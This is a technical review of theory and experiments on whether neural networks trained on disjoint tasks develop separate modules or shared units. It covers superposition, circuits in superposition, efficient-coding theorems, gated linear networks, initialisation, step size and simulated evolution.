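A penalty on each unit also favours sharing. If two tasks use 30 units each, the penalty applies to 60 units when the tasks use separate units and to 30 when they use the same ones. Ordinary weight decay can act as a per-unit penalty, but only under certain conditions. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where several outputs are scored on the same inputs. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights against its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's outputs, so weight decay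 makes the two sets equal in length. The penalty for a unit is then proportional to the product of the two lengths.

Suppose two outputs need the same incoming weights, of length 1, with outgoing weights of 3 and 4. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for two separate units and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for one shared unit. Shenouda and colleagues prove that merging two units always lowers the penalty when they serve different outputs and their incoming weights point in nearly the same direction. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) describes this effect as a hidden sparsity penalty on whole units.

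In their experiment, they generated three labels for each of 50 points with a random network of five units, then trained networks of 150 units to reproduce the labels. Weight decay left five units active, which the outputs shared heavily. A penalty on the weights' absolute values left 85 active with little sharing, and training without a penalty left 130. The sharing does not require similar tasks, since *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) analyses the same kind of network without assuming that the tasks are similar.

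Weight decay does not work against modules when the inputs are disjoint and the heads are scored separately. In that case, a_k and u_k can be rescaled against each other without changing b_k or v_k, so the penalty on a shared unit splits into one term per task, and the reduction from 7 to 5 disappears. Shenouda and colleagues' result depends on both outputs using the same incoming weights.

### Biases and deeper layers

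In most networks, the two tasks also share each unit's bias, the constant in its sum, because the bias is added whichever half of the input is zero. Sharing it often constrains the tasks only slightly. Suppose task 1 needs a unit that switches on above x₁ = 1, and task 2 needs one that switches on above x₂ = 3. A single unit can serve both tasks with a bias of −3 and weights a = 3 on x₁ and b = 1 on x₂. But if task 2 needs a unit that is on at zero and switches off as x₂ rises, the bias has to be positive for task 2 and negative for task 1, so one unit can't serve both tasks this way.

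A second hidden layer matters more. Let W_jk be the weight from unit k in the first layer to unit j in the second. If unit k is active in both tasks and both rely on unit j, both tasks change W_jk. The best value might be 2 for task 1 and −1 for task 2. Swapping pairs of weights between units no longer preserves the loss, because a shared unit's outgoing weights cannot be moved for one task and left in place for the other.

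Using separate first-layer units for each task resolves the conflict, since each unit then has its own outgoing weights. The second layer is then in the same position as the original single layer. Each of its units receives one set of weights from task 1's units and another from task 2's, and connects to each head through a different weight. If the heads are scored separately and there are no biases, overlap in the last hidden layer again has no disadvantage. Disjoint inputs can therefore favour separation in early layers without favouring it in the last hidden layer.

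Shared weights can help when both tasks need the same transformation, because W_jk can serve both and be trained on twice as many examples. Whether training then produces shared or separate pathways depends partly on which develop faster.

### Superposition

In the cases so far, sharing a unit either did no harm or caused error. Researchers who study what single units represent have found many cases in between, where sharing causes some error but saves enough space to be worthwhile. They usually describe a layer's activity in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "contains fur" or "is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the current theory of how a layer can store more features than it has units.

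In the smallest example, a network stores two features in one number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The features f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and both are lost.

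If the features are independent, sharing gives an expected squared error of 2p², while storing only f₁ and always treating f₂ as absent gives p. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of five. If the features never occur together, sharing gives zero error at any frequency. The ReLU is essential because without it, the best readout of independent features explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

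With more features, each gets a direction W_i in the layer's activity. When only feature i is present, at full strength, the error it causes in the readout of feature j is

ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)²

where b_j is the readout's bias. If the two directions point away from each other, W_i·W_j is negative, and with b_j at zero or below the ReLU removes the error entirely. Sharing then causes trouble only when several features are present at once. Accordingly, when Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of mutually exclusive features, the networks stored the members of each pair in opposite directions. They stored features that always occurred together at right angles when there was room.

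*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where only feature A is present and the network has to avoid indicating that B is present, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and their signals get mixed. Mutually exclusive features never cause simultaneous interference, which makes them well suited to superposition. The unwanted 2 from head 1 in the numerical example was alternating interference, and it carried no penalty until the training program began to score it.

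Disjoint tasks automatically create the conditions for superposition. With ten equally common tasks, a feature that belongs to only one of them is absent from at least 90% of inputs and never occurs together with the features of the other nine. Features of the same task often do occur together. When units are scarce, it is therefore most efficient to give features of the same task different units and let features of different tasks share them, which is nearly the opposite of a modular network.

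An experiment by Elhage and colleagues comes close to this case. They trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set always appeared together. Within each set, the network gave the features nearly perpendicular directions. Ten such directions span the whole space, so the two sets had to share it. Both sets could occasionally appear in the same input, so sharing would probably cause less error for strictly disjoint tasks. But with only ten dimensions, the network could not give each of the 20 features its own, so the experiment does not show what training would do with 20 dimensions.

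However, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that a unit can come to serve unrelated features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. In the paper's account, random starting weights can lead several features toward the same unit, and a sparsity penalty or noise can then keep them there. This resembles the chance overlap in the two-task network. If the features never appear together, sharing a unit may not increase the error, in which case separating them would not reduce it.

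Elhage and colleagues also tested whether units can compute for several features at once, instead of only storing them. Their network had 40 hidden units and had to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two units, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 dedicated units could handle only 20 numbers. Each unit helped compute a single absolute value when every number was usually nonzero, but every unit helped compute many when each number was nonzero only once in a thousand inputs.

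### Many small circuits in one network

A task usually needs a circuit, which is a set of connected units that performs a computation over several layers, rather than just a few features. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) asked how many small networks, each performing its own task, could fit inside one large network.

The simplest design assigns each unit of every small network to a random unit of the large one. Two tasks that share a unit give it conflicting inputs if they run at the same time, so the large network can safely run only one task at a time. This was a limitation for Bushnaq and Mendel, but it doesn't affect strictly disjoint tasks, which by definition never run together. To run several tasks at once, their design represents each unit of a small network with many units of the large one and averages their activity, so that a few conflicts do little damage.

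Small networks still interfere with each other even when only one task is active at a time. The large network has too few dimensions to give each small network its own perpendicular set, so the input to the active one also acts as a weak input to the inactive ones. Bushnaq and Mendel later found that they had miscalculated how these errors build up from layer to layer.

Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected the design. Activity leaks from active circuits into inactive ones and returns as noise in the next layer, so the largest errors appear only from the second layer on and are absent from a toy network with one computing layer. This mechanism differs from the conflict over W_jk, but it is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from networks with one hidden layer.

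Their estimate of the greatest number of circuits is, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

T ≈ D² / (z²·d²)

where D is the width of the large network, d the width of each circuit and z the number of circuits active at once. With D = 1,000 and d = 10, dedicated units would have room for 100 circuits. The formula gives 10,000 if one circuit runs at a time, but only 100 if ten do. Running one task at a time is thus what makes sharing so attractive. Capacity for computation still grows much more slowly than capacity for storage, which grows exponentially with D.

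The omitted factors can make a large difference. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test with hand-set weights in which the method worked when T·(d/D)² was below 0.004. In the example above, that limit allows fewer than 40 circuits, which is fewer than dedicated units would allow. Superposition would fit more circuits than dedicated units only if the network were more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. A better design might raise the limit, but the figure of 10,000 is not a forecast for the example network.

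Ablation can still find some structure with this kind of sharing. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's design, each circuit uses a small subset of the large network's units, and a unit of one circuit shares at most one of its copies with any unit of another. If every circuit unit has ten copies, removing all of circuit A's units removes at most about a tenth of the copies that circuit B depends on. A test on A and B alone might therefore find something close to a double dissociation, even though neither circuit has units of its own. Only a test across many tasks would reveal the overlap.

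Circuits can also share weights as well as units. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that in Elhage and colleagues' basic storage network each weight matters to only one circuit, just as in the two-task calculation. Its toy network makes each output a mixture of all the inputs, so the circuits have to share weights. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of weights. They could retrieve each model individually and train it for thousands of steps without interfering much with the others.

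These designs show what weights can do, but gradient descent may not find them. An apparent success on a simpler task was misleading. Researchers had trained 50 units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, and the network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so its units seemed to be computing for several inputs at once. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to the set-up, which had accidentally mixed the inputs slightly into the target answers. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

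*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it handled all 100, with five to seven units working on each input and each unit working on ten to twelve inputs. To see why the loss can matter this much, suppose a network can either get one input right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.13 for the second, so dropping an input is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing units is better.

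Several inputs could be active at once in these networks, which caused errors. Strictly disjoint tasks would remove that source of error, so sharing should be easier to learn, but the experiments did not test this. A shortage of units also doesn't prove that a network computes this way, since *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that several mechanisms can handle more features than there are units.

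Learned circuits may also look different from designed ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks to report, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. Training produced dense circuits, while most theoretical designs for this task set nearly all weights to zero. If larger networks learn the same way, each task's computation may spread over far more units than Linsefors and Bushnaq's design assumes, and removing one task's units would then do more damage to the other tasks.

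## When does theory predict separate representations, and when shared ones?

Several arrangements of units can solve the same disjoint tasks, and theorists have studied two factors that could determine which one a network learns. Penalties on activity and weights favour the arrangement that minimises their sum, while gradient descent favours the one it learns fastest. The resulting arrangement is sometimes modular, but disjoint inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity.

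### The cheapest code

Dorrell and colleagues studied a network that receives several variables, called sources, and has to report all of them. With two sources s₁ and s₂, each hidden unit computes

z = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + b

A linear readout must then recover both sources exactly on every input. Activity cannot be negative, as with the firing rates of brain cells and the output of a ReLU. Among all networks that meet these conditions, the researchers look for the one that minimizes the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. They call the code modular if every unit depends on at most one source.

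Whether the cheapest code is modular depends mostly on the bias b. It has to be large enough to keep z from going negative, but a larger bias raises the unit's average squared activity. Suppose the sources average zero and are uncorrelated. Splitting a mixed unit into two pure units then changes only what the network pays for biases, so mixing is cheaper if

b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is the bias of the mixed unit and b₁ and b₂ are those of the pure units. If both sources can push the mixed unit to its lowest point at the same time, b equals b₁ + b₂ and mixing always costs more. If they never do, a smaller bias is enough and mixing may be cheaper. The weight penalty never favours mixing. For a given strength of encoding, it is lowest when the sources occupy perpendicular directions, as they do in a modular code.

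We can apply this to two small datasets. In the first, both sources vary freely, and the four equally common inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second, only one source is active at a time and the other is zero, so the inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A separate code uses the units s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. A mixed code uses the sum and the difference, (s₁ + s₂ + b)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂ + b)/√2, where b must be 2 for the first dataset and 1 for the second. Both codes have the same weight penalty, so the better code is the one with less activity.

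| Dataset | Average squared activity, separate code | Average squared activity, mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources vary freely | 4 | 6 |
| One source active at a time | 3 | 2 |

This compares only two codes. The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues covers all of them, for any number of sources. First subtract each source's average, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Then build a matrix F with the squares of the lowest values on the diagonal and minus the covariance of each pair of sources everywhere else. This gives the set

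E = { y : yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 }

which for two sources is usually an ellipse. The cheapest code is modular exactly when E lies inside the convex hull of the data, meaning the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. The strength of the weight penalty, λ, does not appear in the test.

In both of our datasets, each source has a minimum of −1 and the covariance is zero, so F is the identity matrix and E is the circle of radius 1. The four points of the first dataset are the corners of a square. The circle fits inside the square, just touching its sides, so the code is modular. The points of the second dataset are the corners of a diamond whose sides are only about 0.71 from the centre, so the circle extends past them and the code is mixed.

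This goes against the guess that tasks with separate inputs get separate units. Here, the code separates the sources when they combine freely and mixes them when they take turns. By the same test, adding a few inputs at the missing corners would make the code modular again. For pictures and sounds, those inputs would be films with soundtracks, which make the tasks overlap.

The theorem allows such inputs to be arbitrarily rare only because it requires an exact readout. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with the corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 1%. The code was modular when errors were heavily penalized, but when the researchers lowered the penalty, the network mixed the sources and made an error on the rare corner.

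### What the prediction depends on

In the second dataset, the network must output zero for whichever source is resting, a strong requirement that many multi-task networks do not face. Removing this requirement does not bring back separate units. If the loss covers only the active source, the single unit s₁ + s₂ + 1 can serve both tasks. Its average squared activity is 2, compared with 3 for two separate units, because the network needs one bias instead of two.

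Where the resting value lies matters more. In the second dataset it is in the middle of each source's range, but many properties of pictures and sounds are absent during the other task, so they rest at the bottom of their range. Suppose s₁ is 1 if a picture contains fur, s₂ is 1 if a sound contains a drumbeat, and both are 0 otherwise. If each feature occurs in a fifth of its own task's inputs, then 10% of all inputs are (1, 0), 10% are (0, 1) and the rest are (0, 0). Pure units need no bias and have an average squared activity of 0.2. The sum-and-difference code has an average of 0.7, because the difference needs a bias to keep it from going negative when there is a drumbeat, and that bias keeps the unit active when neither feature is present.

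For this example, the theorem's inequalities imply separate units as long as each feature occurs in less than half of its own task's inputs. Mixed units with two positive weights require the same amount of activity as separate units, but the readout then needs larger weights to tell fur from drums. If the features are more common than that, a unit that is active only when both are absent incurs a smaller penalty, so the representation becomes mixed. The two-task calculation fits this pattern. Its inputs were zero by default and otherwise positive, and weight decay favoured separate units once leaked activity counted as an error.

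*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a related result for exponentially distributed variables, which are never negative and usually small. If activity is non-negative and energy use is penalized, each unit in the best code aligns with a single variable. So the code that uses the least energy for disjoint tasks can be separate or mixed, depending on whether the sources rest at the bottom or in the middle of their range. Both results concern networks with enough units. Dorrell and colleagues assume more units than sources, so there is no shortage of units to make superposition useful.

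The prediction also depends on how the inputs mix the sources. The original theorem assumes that the network receives them unmixed. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends it to networks that have to reconstruct linear mixtures of the sources, like the blended version of the picture-and-sound data. A mixture that only rotates the sources changes nothing. But if two sources push the inputs in similar or opposing directions, the weight penalty encourages the hidden layer to align them too. This can mix sources that would otherwise have separate units, or separate sources that would otherwise mix. With mixed inputs, the exact condition also depends on the strength of the weight penalty.

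Another gap is that the theorem's units never switch off, whereas a ReLU outputs zero for part of its input range. Four ReLU units could each handle half the range of one source, such as s₁ above zero or s₂ below zero. In our second dataset, this does not beat mixing, because with the same activity and readout penalties, the four half-units need four times as much squared input weight as the mixed pair. This comparison rules out only one alternative, so experiments must test whether the theory holds for real ReLU networks.

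### Cutting corners

In the simplest experiment, Dorrell and colleagues showed a network an 81-pixel image with one pixel lit. The image was divided into nine regions of nine pixels, and the network had to report the lit pixel's region ("where") and its position within that region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. The network had 25 hidden units under biological constraints: ReLU activations and penalties on weights and activity. When every combination of "what" and "where" appeared equally often in the data, the hidden units split into a "what" group and a "where" group. Without the constraints, units responded to both variables.

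The researchers then removed combinations from the training data. Taking out one combination from a corner, where both numbers are extreme, preserved modularity, but taking out more from the same corner produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonals did not produce mixed units, even when these included one from each corner. Repeating some combinations to correlate the two variables caused less mixing than removing corners did, even when the mutual information between the variables was the same. The same pattern appeared in a network that compressed three variables and in one that compressed 12,288 images with six known factors, with modularity measured by CInfoM.

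Recurrent networks gave similar results. Linear networks trained to produce two waves of different frequencies kept the waves in separate units unless one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, in which case some combinations of high and low values never occur. Other networks moved through simulated rooms and had to output their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was in one of two fixed places. Position and reward stayed in separate units until every room used the fixed places, so a minority of rooms where the reward could be anywhere was enough to keep the code modular.

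These experiments support the claim that missing extremes matter more than correlation. Both variables had a meaningful value on every input, so the experiments do not test disjoint tasks, and the prediction for those tasks rests on the theorem alone.

Dorrell and colleagues also show how a modular network can look mixed. They trained networks to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit tracked one object. When they analysed the units using the positions of only two objects, the units that tracked the third seemed to respond to both. Researchers who find mixed units may therefore have left out a variable.

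### The fastest code

The energy argument compares finished networks and doesn't cover how training produces them. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses training itself, using gated deep linear networks. The units in such a network are linear, but for each input a set of gates switches some units or connections off. The researcher chooses in advance which gates open for which input. Because everything between the gates is linear, researchers can often work out the course of learning exactly. The gates still let the network compute nonlinear functions, and in a small test its learning curve closely matched that of an ordinary ReLU network.

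Their main example has M input domains and M output domains, joined by two hidden layers. On each trial, one input domain is active and the network must send the right answer to one output domain. Each input domain has its own units, so the inputs are disjoint, like pictures and sounds. The gates shut off all the other inputs and outputs, but the connections between the hidden layers stay open for every task. The same rule turns inputs into answers for all M² pairs of input and output domains.

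The network could give each route its own pathway through the hidden layers, or send several routes through the same one. Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden pathway. If training covers all routes, the weights grow according to

τ·dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₂·B₁ · (S − B₂·B₁²·D)

τ·dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · (S − B₂·B₁²·D)

Here B₁ is the strength of the input and output weights for one pattern in the data, and B₂ is the strength of the weights between the hidden layers. S measures how strongly inputs and answers are correlated, D measures how much the inputs vary, and τ sets the time scale. The last bracket measures how much the pathway still has to learn, and the weights stop growing when it reaches zero.

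With ten domains on each side there are 100 routes. A dedicated pathway has P = 1, so both equations start with the factor 1/100. A fully shared pathway has P = 100, which raises the factor to 1/10 in the first equation and 1 in the second. For the same weights and the same remaining error, the shared pathway's outer layers learn ten times as fast and its middle layer 100 times as fast, because shared weights are trained on more tasks. If a network contains both kinds of pathway, they race to reduce the error (hence the paper's title), and the shared one removes most of it before the dedicated ones have grown much.

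In simulations with seven input domains and seven output domains, the network learned one shared representation for disjoint inputs rather than a separate module for each domain. Matching inputs from different domains came to produce the same activity in the first hidden layer. The network also gave correct answers for pairings of input and output domains it had never been trained on, because the result from any input domain could be used for any output domain.

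*The Neural Race Reduction* explains sharing by speed, but there is also a statistical reason for it. *The Information-Theoretic Benefit of Shared Representations under Orthogonality Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work in which shared representations improve learning when there are many tasks and one common feature generates them all.

### When the race favours sharing only weakly

This pull is stronger when the network is trained to map each input domain to more output domains. Saxe and colleagues found that, with ten domains, shared pathways dominated reliably only once training covered about 40% of the routes from input to output domains. When each input domain was trained with only a few outputs, the error on untrained routes stayed large, which means the domains had not come to share one representation.

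They found a similar threshold with real images. They rotated the inputs differently for each input domain and rearranged the labels differently for each output domain. With 40 domains of CIFAR-10 photographs (1,600 routes) and 100 domains of handwritten digits (10,000 routes), performance on unpractised routes again became nearly as good as on practised ones at about 40%.

Block-structured data usually lie at the other end of this scale. Each input domain is paired with one output domain, as when pictures map to animal names and sounds to instrument names. With ten such tasks, training covers only 10% of the possible routes. Sharing gains less here because each input weight and each output weight lies on only one trained route whether or not the hidden layer is shared, so only the middle layer gets extra training.

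Another difference is that nothing forces the domains to share a format. When several input domains feed the same output domain, one set of output weights has to work for all of them, which is easiest if their hidden-layer representations are similar. When each domain has its own output, each set of output weights can adapt to its own input. For the same reason, the 40% figure should not be applied to two tasks. Training on pictures and sounds covers two of the four possible routes, or 50%, but each domain still has only one output.

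The race also depends on all routes needing the same mapping. That would hold for a language model trained on two copies of one language with separate vocabularies, but naming animals from pictures and naming instruments from sounds are different problems. They might share some steps, such as detecting edges in the picture and sudden changes in the sound's pattern, and the race would favour sharing only for those steps.

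Weak pressure to share a representation need not push domains into separate units. Two domains with different representations may still use the same units, with their activity running in different directions. Every domain could use the middle of Saxe and colleagues' network, so poor performance on unpractised routes shows that the representations differed, but it does not show whether each domain had its own units.

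### Initial weights and step size

The outcome of the race also depends on the size of the initial weights. Saxe and colleagues varied this size, and every network reached zero training error, but only those that started from small weights shared a representation and handled unpractised routes. Large random weights already provide enough varied features to solve the task, so training barely changes the hidden layers. Theorists call this lazy learning, in contrast to feature learning from small weights. Each domain keeps the random representation it started with, though here too the different representations may use the same units.

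Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, show that size is not the only thing that counts. They analyse two linear units that learn the same task side by side. Each unit has an imbalance, which is the square of its outgoing weight minus the sum of its squared incoming weights, and this stays constant throughout training. After standardising the inputs, the speed of learning depends on

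k = √(4s² + imbalance²)

where s is the strength of the correlation to be learned. With s = 1, a balanced unit has k = 2 and a unit with an imbalance of 3 has k = 3.6. If the faster unit finishes before the slower one has begun, it does the whole task alone. The analysis covers only units whose outgoing weights are the larger ones, since large incoming weights push a network toward lazy learning.

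Here "specialisation" means that one unit carries a function while the others stay idle, not that each task has its own unit. Earlier work had found that sigmoidal units (smooth units whose output levels off at both ends) specialise and ReLU units do not. Jarvis and colleagues reversed this by choosing the initial weights, producing a ReLU network that specialised and a sigmoidal one that did not. A claim that a type of network does or does not form modules may therefore hold only for the initial weights used to test it.

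These analyses also assume very small training steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies several parallel pathways that could all learn the same function. With small steps, the pathway with a slight head start takes over. With larger steps, the function first concentrates in one pathway and then spreads out again.

A solution that relies on one pathway is sharp, meaning that the slope of the loss changes quickly around it. Gradient descent can settle in a solution only if the step size η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. For two pathways of 20 layers each and a target strength of 1, the sharpness is 20 if one pathway does all the work and about 10.7 if they share it equally. Step sizes above 0.1 make the one-pathway solution unstable, while the balanced one remains stable up to about 0.19. Between those values,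 the network overshoots back and forth, and each pair of steps moves a little of the work from the stronger pathway to the weaker one.

In general, spreading a function equally over H pathways of L layers multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L − 1). This factor is 1 when L = 2, so spreading leaves sharpness unchanged in networks with one hidden layer and reduces it more in deeper ones. Kim and Lee saw the same redistribution in a network with three layers of weights and tanh units. In deep networks trained with large steps, a function may therefore spread over several pathways, even though the small-step theory predicts that only one will carry it. This would make it harder to find a part whose removal harms only that function.

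### Units that serve every context but one

In the routing task, the researchers chose the gates, but an ordinary ReLU network has to learn which units are active on which inputs. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a network learns in a task with context cues. Each input named an object and one of three contexts, and the network had to list the object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, and others appeared in only one.

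The researchers built a gated linear network whose learning curve and outputs matched those of the ReLU network. It had four pathways. One was active in every context and learned the average answer, and each of the other three was active in two of the three contexts. They call this structured mixed selectivity because the units respond to several contexts, but in a regular pattern. They did not find a separate group of units for each context, which one might have expected.

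Together, such pathways can produce an answer for a single context because they cancel each other's errors. Suppose an object has a property in context 1 only, and ignore the common pathway. Call the other pathways 12, 13 and 23, after the contexts in which they are active. If pathways 12 and 13 each contribute ½ and pathway 23 contributes −½, the total is ½ + ½ = 1 in context 1 and ½ − ½ = 0 in contexts 2 and 3.

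The network develops this arrangement because it learns faster. A pathway active in two contexts learns from two thirds of the inputs, while one active in a single context learns from only one third. To show that no alternative is faster, Jarvis and colleagues first proved that a unit in a single hidden layer can usefully switch on and off only by context or in response to a single input. They then proved that removing input features or outputs from a pathway never makes it learn faster. This left two ways of dividing the contexts, which they compared by simulation. Pathways for single contexts learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's learning curve.

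The tendency grew with the number of contexts. With C contexts, each context pathway was active in all but one, so with five contexts a typical unit served four. Adding a second hidden layer did not help separate the contexts either. It let the network combine object and context before switching units off, but the first layer's units were then active on every input, and the second layer's pathways again each served two of the three contexts.

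As with circuits in superposition, an ablation test on only two tasks could miss this sharing. In the simplified example, removing pathway 12 harms performance in contexts 1 and 2, and removing pathway 23 harms performance in contexts 2 and 3. A researcher who tested only contexts 1 and 3 would find a perfect double dissociation.

For tasks with disjoint inputs, I would expect a weaker version of this effect.

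The same objects appeared in every context, so a unit that served two contexts could use the same input weights in both. Units that serve both pictures and sounds need separate input weights for each, which removes much of the gain in speed. A matching gated network is informative only if it has few pathways, and the right gates become difficult to find in larger tasks.

### When built-in modules specialise

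If training does not produce modules, an engineer can build them into the network, but the modules may still fail to specialise. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues analysed this in linear networks in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023). In their example, eight objects differ in three two-valued features, such as size, shape and colour. The input contains these features and eight further numbers that identify the object. Some outputs depend only on the three features, and others are unique to each object.

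A network that learned the first kind of output from the three features alone could generalise from four randomly chosen objects 91% of the time. A network that also relies on the object markers needs all eight. The researchers proved that a fully connected network relies partly on the markers for every dataset in the family they studied. Features and markers appear together, so both are correlated with both kinds of output, and gradient descent learns them as one pattern.

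Giving each kind of output its own hidden layer helped only partly, because the markers could still influence the feature-based outputs. The modules specialised fully only when their inputs and outputs were both completely separate. A test with images of three handwritten digits side by side gave a similar result. One set of labels named each digit and another named the whole number from 0 to 999. A network with a separate stream for each set of labels learned to name the digits in new images with almost no error, while a network with shared layers generalised less well.

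Disjoint tasks meet this demanding condition without being designed to. Suppose a linear network receives pictures and sounds separately, and the target for each task's outputs is zero during the other task. Picture inputs then have no correlation with instrument labels, so no learned pattern connects them. But as in the two-task network with both heads scored, this lack of connection requires only separate subspaces. Separate units would need a further cause, such as the limit on negative activity in Dorrell and colleagues' model.

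### Conditions and predictions

The table applies these theories to the kinds of data and training discussed above. The second, third and last rows apply the theorems to disjoint tasks, which the original experiments did not test.

| Condition | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The network reports all variables on every input, and all extreme combinations occur | Separate units | Dorrell and colleagues |
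| One variable is active at a time, and the other rests in the middle of its range | Mixed units | Dorrell and colleagues |
| One variable is active at a time, and both are usually at the bottom of their range | Separate units, if there are enough of them | Dorrell and colleagues |
| Many input domains need the same mapping, each is trained with at least about 40% of the output domains, and initial weights are small | One shared representation | Saxe and colleagues |
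| Each input domain has only one or a few output domains | Weak pull toward sharing | Saxe and colleagues |
| Initial weights are large | Different representations for each domain, not necessarily in different units | Saxe and colleagues |
| Training steps are large and the network has more than one hidden layer | Each function spreads over parallel pathways | Kim and Lee |
| Tasks use the same inputs plus a context cue, in a ReLU network | Units that serve all contexts but one, plus units that serve all | Jarvis and colleagues |
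| Inputs and outputs are both disjoint, in a linear network scored on every output | Separate subspaces, not necessarily separate units | Jarvis and colleagues |

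## Do changing goals or costly connections make simulated evolution produce modules?

Biologists have long asked why living things are modular. Animals have a separate heart and liver, and networks of interacting genes divide into groups, but networks evolved on a computer usually don't divide into separate parts, even when the problem does. In simulated evolution, a program scores a population of networks on a task, copies the best ones and makes small random changes (mutations) to the copies. It repeats this for thousands of generations. The program calculates no gradient, so a useless connection can persist as long as it does no harm.

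Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, argue that simulated evolution tends to produce non-modular solutions because they far outnumber modular ones and usually score slightly better. Even a population that starts with modules soon loses them, because many possible mutations link two modules, and at least one of these almost always raises the score.

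### Goals that switch

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tried changing the task during evolution. They evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each circuit received four inputs and had one of two goals:

G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals contain the same two subgoals and differ only in how they combine them. Kashtan and Alon called such tasks modularly varying goals.

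With G₁ as a permanent goal, evolution typically produced compact circuits without modules, such as one with 10 gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it typically produced larger circuits with modules. One example had 11 gates in three groups, one for each XOR and a third that combined their results. Only the third group had to change after a switch. In a circuit without modules, turning AND into OR may take many changes at once, so lineages with modules adapt sooner and leave more descendants.

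Kashtan and Alon reported the same effect in small neural networks. Each network received an image four pixels wide and two high, known as the retina. The goal alternated between detecting whether both the left and right sides contained an object and detecting whether at least one did. The networks developed one module for each side and a small part that joined them.

Switching goals also shortened the search for a perfect solution, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the goal. In the logic circuits, the speedup rose roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took 100 times as long to reach had about 25 times the speedup. But the goals had to share subgoals. Switching between random goals usually produced no modules and rarely sped up the search.

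### A model small enough to solve by hand

To explain these results, Kashtan and colleagues replaced the circuit with a matrix A that turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs. The fitness of A depends on how close the outputs come to a target u, minus a small charge for large entries:

F = F₀ − |Av − u|² − ε · Σ a_ij²

Here F₀ is the highest possible benefit and ε is a small positive number. With two inputs and two outputs, the first output is a₁₁·v₁ + a₁₂·v₂. The matrix is modular if each output uses only its own input, which means a₁₂ and a₂₁ are zero.

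Suppose goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The first row of A must then satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The modular row (1, 0) and the row (½, ½) both satisfy this, but the squared entries add up to 1 in the modular row and only ½ in the other. If the goal never changes, the best matrix is therefore the one in which both outputs use both inputs equally.

Goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. When this is the only goal, the best solution is also mixed, (½, −½). The solutions to each goal form a line, and the two lines cross only at (1, 0), the modular solution.

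Selection moves A in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Suppose the first row starts at (0.2, 0.6). Under goal 1, the sum is 0.2 too low, so both entries rise by 0.1, to (0.3, 0.7). After the switch to goal 2, the first entry minus the second has to rise from −0.4 to 1, so the first entry gains 0.7 and the second loses 0.7, which gives (1, 0). The second row reaches (0, 1) in the same way. A now satisfies both goals, and further switches barely change it.

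This ignores the penalty on large entries, which acts much more slowly. In the model's units, A approaches the line for the current goal at a rate of about 4, then moves along it toward the mixed solution at a rate of 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the movement along the line is 200 times slower than the approach, so the goal can switch many times before that movement has much effect. If the goal stops switching, the movement continues and the modules gradually disappear.

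The modular solution prevails here even though its penalty is larger. In an example with three inputs and three outputs, the squared entries of the modular matrix add up to 5, compared with 3.7 for the best matrix for one fixed goal.

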